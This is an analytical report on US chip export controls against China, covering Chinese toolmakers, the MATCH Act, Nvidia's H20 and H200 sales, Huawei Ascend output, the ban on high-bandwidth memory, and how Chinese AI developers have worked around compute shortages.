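Rhodium shares part of the toolmakers' worry. *Slaying Self-Reliance* called it an "uncomfortable truth" that the controls had so far accelerated China's campaign to make its own tools. Sales at the five largest listed Chinese makers of wafer-processing tools had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters. BIS responded by putting nearly every prominent Chinese maker of these tools on the Entity List. Rhodium expected the listings to have little immediate effect, because these firms had spent years stockpiling parts and reducing their dependence on American suppliers.

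Naura and AMEC, the strongest Chinese toolmakers, had made progress in etching and deposition, but their tools were still significantly behind the best foreign ones. Chinese makers of inspection equipment and of ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in the silicon, were only starting out.

Goujon and colleagues found that in the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024, the China sales of the five leading foreign toolmakers shrank by an average of 3% a year, while those of the top five Chinese firms grew by 36% a year. Over the whole period, those rates would compound to a fall of about 5% for the foreign firms and growth of about 70% for the Chinese ones. In late 2025 Naura overtook KLA and Tokyo Electron to become the third-largest supplier of non-lithography tools in China.

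Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market, and their sales there are still high after a 3% annual decline from the boom. In December 2024, Rhodium expected the boom to "quickly dissipate" if allies aligned their controls with Washington's. The allies only partly did so, and sales have fallen slowly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls harm American firms. Sales figures support that view less for 2023, when American toolmakers also benefited from the boom, than for the years ahead. A Chinese factory that has adapted its production to Naura's machines has less reason to return to an American supplier, even if Washington relaxes the rules. It is hard to say how much of the growth of Chinese toolmakers the controls caused, because Beijing was subsidising them anyway and its latest national chip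 fund is worth $47.5 billion.

### The MATCH Act

Goujon and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that the Trump administration would be much less patient with allies than its predecessor, but in 2026 the push to align allies' controls came from Congress. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April, and the House had its own version. The office of Senator Kim, one of the four, complained in a summary that allied firms could still supply tools and servicing that American firms could not, so the gap that Rhodium described was evidently still open.

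The bill as introduced would ban selling or servicing "chokepoint" tools anywhere in China. These are tools China can't make itself, and immersion DUV machines are the main example. The bill would also cut off foreign tools and support to every facility run by SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington expanded the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Because the bans make no exception for mature production, they would threaten the part of the toolmakers' business that earlier rules tried to spare.

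ASML has the most to lose, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is well above Rhodium's highest estimate in 2022 for all four American firms together. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that in November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

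Goujon and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the bill could threaten Chinese production, because China's advanced lithography, etching and deposition machines would risk degrading and eventually failing without foreign maintenance. SMIC and CXMT would be more vulnerable than YMTC, which uses more local tools. They also warned that China could retaliate by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or the magnets that toolmakers need.

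On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By then negotiators had softened the provision that matters most to ASML. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas the earlier text had banned such servicing outright. If the bill passes in that form, its effect on SMIC's machines will depend on how often the US government grants permission.

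## What the controls mean for Chinese AI computing power

Chinese AI developers can buy foreign chips, buy Chinese ones, or rent time on machines abroad. US controls have limited the first two far more than the third.

### The chip Nvidia could still sell

Under the October 2023 test, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its performance density (TPP per square millimetre) is 5.92 or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6.04, meets both conditions. If Nvidia cut the A100 into thirds, each piece would have a TPP of 1,664, but its density would still be 6.04, so BIS would restrict it too.

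Goujon and Kleinhans summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" developing a powerful chip for China, because the rules would catch up. Nvidia did bother. BIS issued the rules on October 17, and by November 9 Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported. The most powerful was the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. That gives a TPP of:

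148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance is above 1,600, so whether it is banned depends on its performance density. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, less than half the limit. The H20 is about as large as the A100 but does less than half the arithmetic. Nvidia could have raised the performance of a chip that size to almost 4,800 without a ban. It may have kept performance lower because BIS also requires sellers to notify it before exporting chips just under the limits to China.

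The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, yet Patel, Nishball and Xie found that one of the new chips (the H20, according to their headline) was over 20% faster than the H100 at running trained models (inference). This is possible because the 2023 test didn't cover memory, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 4 terabytes a second.

A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each shows why memory matters so much. To produce one token, roughly a word, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes half a millisecond, so a faster processor would save almost no time. Arithmetic counts for more when a data centre answers many users at once, because one reading of the parameters can serve them all. Training, by contrast, uses huge numbers of chips for long periods to do as much arithmetic as possible,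 so the cut in TPP slows it directly.

Nvidia sold about a million AI chips in China in 2024, according to estimates that Rhodium Group cites. In February 2025, Goujon and colleagues expected the ban to expand to chips below the threshold, and on April 9 the administration restricted the H20, one such chip. The restriction took 18 months to arrive and lasted only three months.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

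Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. It lost access to TSMC in 2020 and needed at least two years to redesign the Ascend 910 and have it made in China, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET concludes that US controls almost certainly slowed Huawei down.

Huawei then regained access to TSMC through intermediaries. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published in July 2025, names two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, that ordered Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) from TSMC on Huawei's behalf. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at over two million dies and says TSMC faced a fine of $1 billion. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count more than 2.9 million, which would be enough for about 1.45 million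 Ascend 910C chips at two dies each.

These dies make it hard to tell from Ascend shipments how well SMIC was doing. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire writes that TSMC may have made nearly all the recent Ascends and SMIC few or none. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have ample capacity by the end of 2025. Rhodium Group didn't choose between such views and treated the uncertainty as a reason not to declare the controls a failure yet.

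### The ban on high-bandwidth memory

Huawei's Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When BIS banned HBM sales to China in December 2024, no Chinese company could make HBM2E, the type Huawei was using from Samsung. But the press had reported the plan six months earlier, and BIS gave suppliers another month before the ban took effect. Rhodium Group predicted a "furious rush" to buy HBM.

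It was right. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in that month alone, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. At that ratio, Samsung's shipments during the grace period were enough for about 860,000 chips, slightly more than the highest estimates of Huawei's output for all of 2025.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and, without smuggling, to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026. They expected CXMT, the leading Chinese supplier, to produce enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026, to 1.5 million chips. Half of these would be a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which apparently replaces HBM with slower memory that CXMT can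 make in large quantities. Another 430,000 would rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

The ban therefore hurt the quality of Huawei's chips more than their quantity. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, which is half as fast as the 910C and much slower than the H20. Huawei sells it for the first stage of inference, in which the chip processes the user's prompt and needs relatively little memory bandwidth.

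### How much computing power Huawei adds

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US government, cited by Rhodium Group | 200,000 |
| Other estimates cited by Rhodium Group, including the TSMC dies | 700,000 or more |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |

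McGuire says his high case is double the highest public estimate, but three months earlier Patel and colleagues had published an estimate slightly higher than his. His "aggressive" assumption for 2025 is therefore close to what others consider most likely.

Rhodium Group wrote in July 2025 that Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year. McGuire's assumptions imply 3.6 million for the whole year. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, so some of the difference may come from counting dies instead of chips.

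The number of chips also understates Nvidia's lead, because the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire multiplies each company's output by the TPP of its chips. Even in his high case, Huawei produced about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, and the figure falls to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI, using its own production model, puts it at just under 4% for 2026. Neither estimate accounts for Huawei's less mature software, which probably widens the gap in practice.

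Goujon and colleagues estimate that SMIC's 7nm lines could supply 1.2 million Ascends in 2027 if Huawei gets a quarter of the capacity and yields are poor. With half the capacity and a 50% yield, they estimate more than 6 million. They call this a large deficit, although Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwells in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. The deficit is clearer in computing power. McGuire's 2% figure assumes 4 million Ascends, so 6 million of the same chips would provide about 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Goujon and colleagues also doubt that China will have enough HBM to finish so many chips, since CXMT has yet to prove that it can mass-produce the newer HBM3.

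### DeepSeek and the case for computing power

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek charged roughly 4% of OpenAI's price. Some observers thought this discredited the chip controls, because a firm with limited hardware had nearly matched the best American model.

*Silent Saboteurs*, which Rhodium published a month later, rejects that conclusion. Goujon and colleagues accept that R1 was cheap to run. Nebius, a cloud company outside China with no reason to subsidise DeepSeek, offered it for only slightly more than DeepSeek did. But when a more efficient method appears, developers with more chips can use it to build a stronger model. Reasoning models also give better answers when they have more computing time, so they increase the demand for chips. Goujon and colleagues also cite the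 Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, some of which China could no longer legally buy, and said that US controls were a serious obstacle. Its app topped download charts in late January but quickly lost momentum because DeepSeek couldn't serve all the new users. Many soon ran its models through American cloud companies instead. They could do this because DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that define it, so anyone with suitable chips could run it. Goujon and colleagues thought R1 mattered mainly because this openness made advanced reasoning models available everywhere and cast doubt on the returns from expensive closed ones.

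Rhodium Group wrote that "the jury is still out" on the controls. Washington had spent two years closing loopholes, and Huawei still had its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the effect to show once Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through data centres outside China while Chinese developers fell back on older hardware.

The hardware gap widened, as BIS predicted. According to Goujon and colleagues, American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. But Chinese developers still narrowed the gap in what their models could do, and BIS's prediction about AI development hasn't come true so far.

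### Freeze-in-place or sliding scale

In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Rhodium Group saw this as a possible shift from a "freeze-in-place" policy to a "sliding scale". Under freeze-in-place, the limit on what American firms may sell stays fixed or tightens, even when China can make something similar. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, so that American firms can keep competing in China.

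The administration argued that a fixed limit would hand China's market to Huawei as soon as Huawei could make chips that exceeded it. Huawei could then use the revenue to develop better Ascend chips and export them. If Nvidia kept selling in China, Chinese developers would keep writing programs for its CUDA software, and Huawei would struggle to find users for its alternative. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that nobody could stop Chinese innovation.

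Rhodium agreed that Chinese developers need reliable hardware and were sure to buy H20s, and it thought that keeping China dependent might have worked before October 2022. But it identified six assumptions behind the policy and found most of them doubtful or untested. The least convincing were that the appeal of Nvidia's better products would outweigh Chinese buyers' fear of being cut off again, and that Beijing would let them choose.

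Over the previous three years, Chinese buyers had learned that Washington could withdraw a chip at any time. Under a sliding scale, Washington would have to offer better American chips whenever Huawei's improved, which gave buyers another reason to support Huawei. Huawei was also reportedly working on software to run CUDA-based models on its Ascend chips. It had made a similar transition in phones, where it supported Android apps until its own operating system was ready. Beijing's energy-efficiency rules already barred the H20, though nobody enforced them.

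Rhodium also questioned the idea that inference chips are harmless. China wants to put AI into factories, logistics and vehicles, which requires a great deal of inference. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing Huawei's, because Huawei can't meet Chinese demand and Beijing will guarantee it customers in any case.

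The administration was inconsistent about its motive. Lutnick linked the H20 to Chinese exports of rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such deal. Rhodium therefore distinguished "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking tools, from "transactional" ones that Washington might trade for something else. The H20 control now looked transactional, which gave China a reason to press for more concessions.

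### From the H20 to the H200

Rhodium expected a sliding scale to lead to sales of more advanced chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The decision went further than a sliding scale would justify, because American firms didn't need the H200 to match what China could make. According to McGuire, Huawei doesn't plan to release a chip that beats the H200 until late 2027.

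CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains the terms. The chips must pass through an American laboratory for testing, which lets the government collect 25% of their value as an import tariff. Sales of each model to China may not exceed half of its sales to US customers. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them in the United States, so China could buy:

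2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000

With a similar AMD chip included, the limit is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. CNAS says this is over twice China's own production in 2026, which it estimates at 390,000 H200 equivalents. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000 H100 equivalents. Because the H100 and H200 have the same TPP, the permitted imports would only about match domestic production on that estimate. The imported chips would still be more useful to a developer, since many of the Ascends lack HBM.

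Beijing then intervened, as Rhodium had thought it might. Customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 a negotiating tactic, since its firms badly needed the chips. CNAS thinks the ambiguity over the H200 also protected demand for Huawei. Under either explanation, the administration was wrong to expect that good products alone would keep China dependent. But because China refused the chips, the sales also didn't give it the large boost that critics feared.

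### How the August 2026 report scores chips and models

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares China with the "G7+", a bloc made up of the G7, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan and a few other partners. Goujon and colleagues score each layer of AI technology from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant), mostly by share of world production. In their examples, the score works out to four times the share, so a bloc that makes 86% of a tool gets 3.4. The score for semiconductors is the average of five parts.

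| Part | G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Materials | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Mature chips | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Advanced chips | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Memory | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Semiconductors overall | 3.2 | 0.6 |

The United States contributes only 0.7 of the bloc's 3.2, partly because the index generally counts chips where they are made, and Nvidia's are made in Taiwan. Chip design has no score of its own, though Goujon and colleagues call it the industry's most valuable segment. The index therefore understates American strength and shows how much the controls depend on allies.

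Both sides score 2.7 for AI models. Goujon and colleagues calculate this score by averaging performance on benchmarks and share of downloads of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers had 41% of those downloads in 2025, and American developers had 31%. American developers lead on performance. They have made every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by three to 14 months.

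"Parity" is therefore misleading. If downloads are scored like production shares, China's 41% earns about 1.6, so it would need a performance score of about 3.8 for the two to average 2.7. A country that is always behind would then get nearly full marks for performance. Downloads also leave out the closed models that American companies sell. Goujon and colleagues used downloads because they had no reliable market shares covering both open and closed models.

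They also score their two scenarios for 2035, which they present as choices, not predictions. In the optimistic scenario, "Winning", the chip scores appear to stay at 3.2 for the US and 0.6 for China, while the model scores move to 3.4 and 1.8. American developers' advantage in computing power grows so large that cheap Chinese models are no longer good enough. In "Game Over", China makes huge numbers of adequate chips, which lets it nearly catch up with the US in chips, at 1.8 against 2.2, and move ahead in models, at 3.1 against 2.7.

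A weakness of the "Winning" scenario is that its result still depends on tool controls working. The scenario's allies no longer count on those controls to freeze Chinese production, but the appendix attributes China's chip shortage to its lack of banned foreign tools.

Electricity won't limit China in the same way. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have enough spare power in 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. Chinese chips need 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so with them China could do only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of American hardware. That would still match American computing power if China had the chips.

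### What near-parity in models implies

Chinese developers think the controls have had a significant effect, even if Chinese models are only months behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States was mainly in computing power. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese firms could manage only tens of billions.

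The shortage should also hurt China more as it uses AI more widely. The government wants AI in 70% of the economy by 2027, and Goujon and colleagues argue that running complex AI agents at that scale will require far more data centres. Chinese cloud companies have almost no market share abroad. But the shortage does little to stop Chinese models from spreading, because foreign users can run open-weight models on their own Nvidia chips.

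Chinese developers have also worked around the shortage by writing more efficient software, smuggling chips and renting foreign computers. US rules let them rent American chips that they are not allowed to own. They also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which avoids much of the cost of developing a model from scratch. Chip controls do little to prevent this, since the developer needs only access to the stronger model's answers.

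In August 2026 Goujon and colleagues reported that the US government was considering penalties for industrial-scale distillation and tighter limits on Chinese access to American computing power. It could also require cloud companies and AI developers to check more strictly who their customers are. Such measures would test how well Chinese developers can keep up without American technology.

If Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models, blocking access to them would make the chip controls more effective. If efficient software matters more, Chinese developers could stay close to their American rivals even after a crackdown on distillation. Goujon and colleagues say it will remain hard to tell which matters more without enforceable ways to see who is renting the chips and who is distilling the models.
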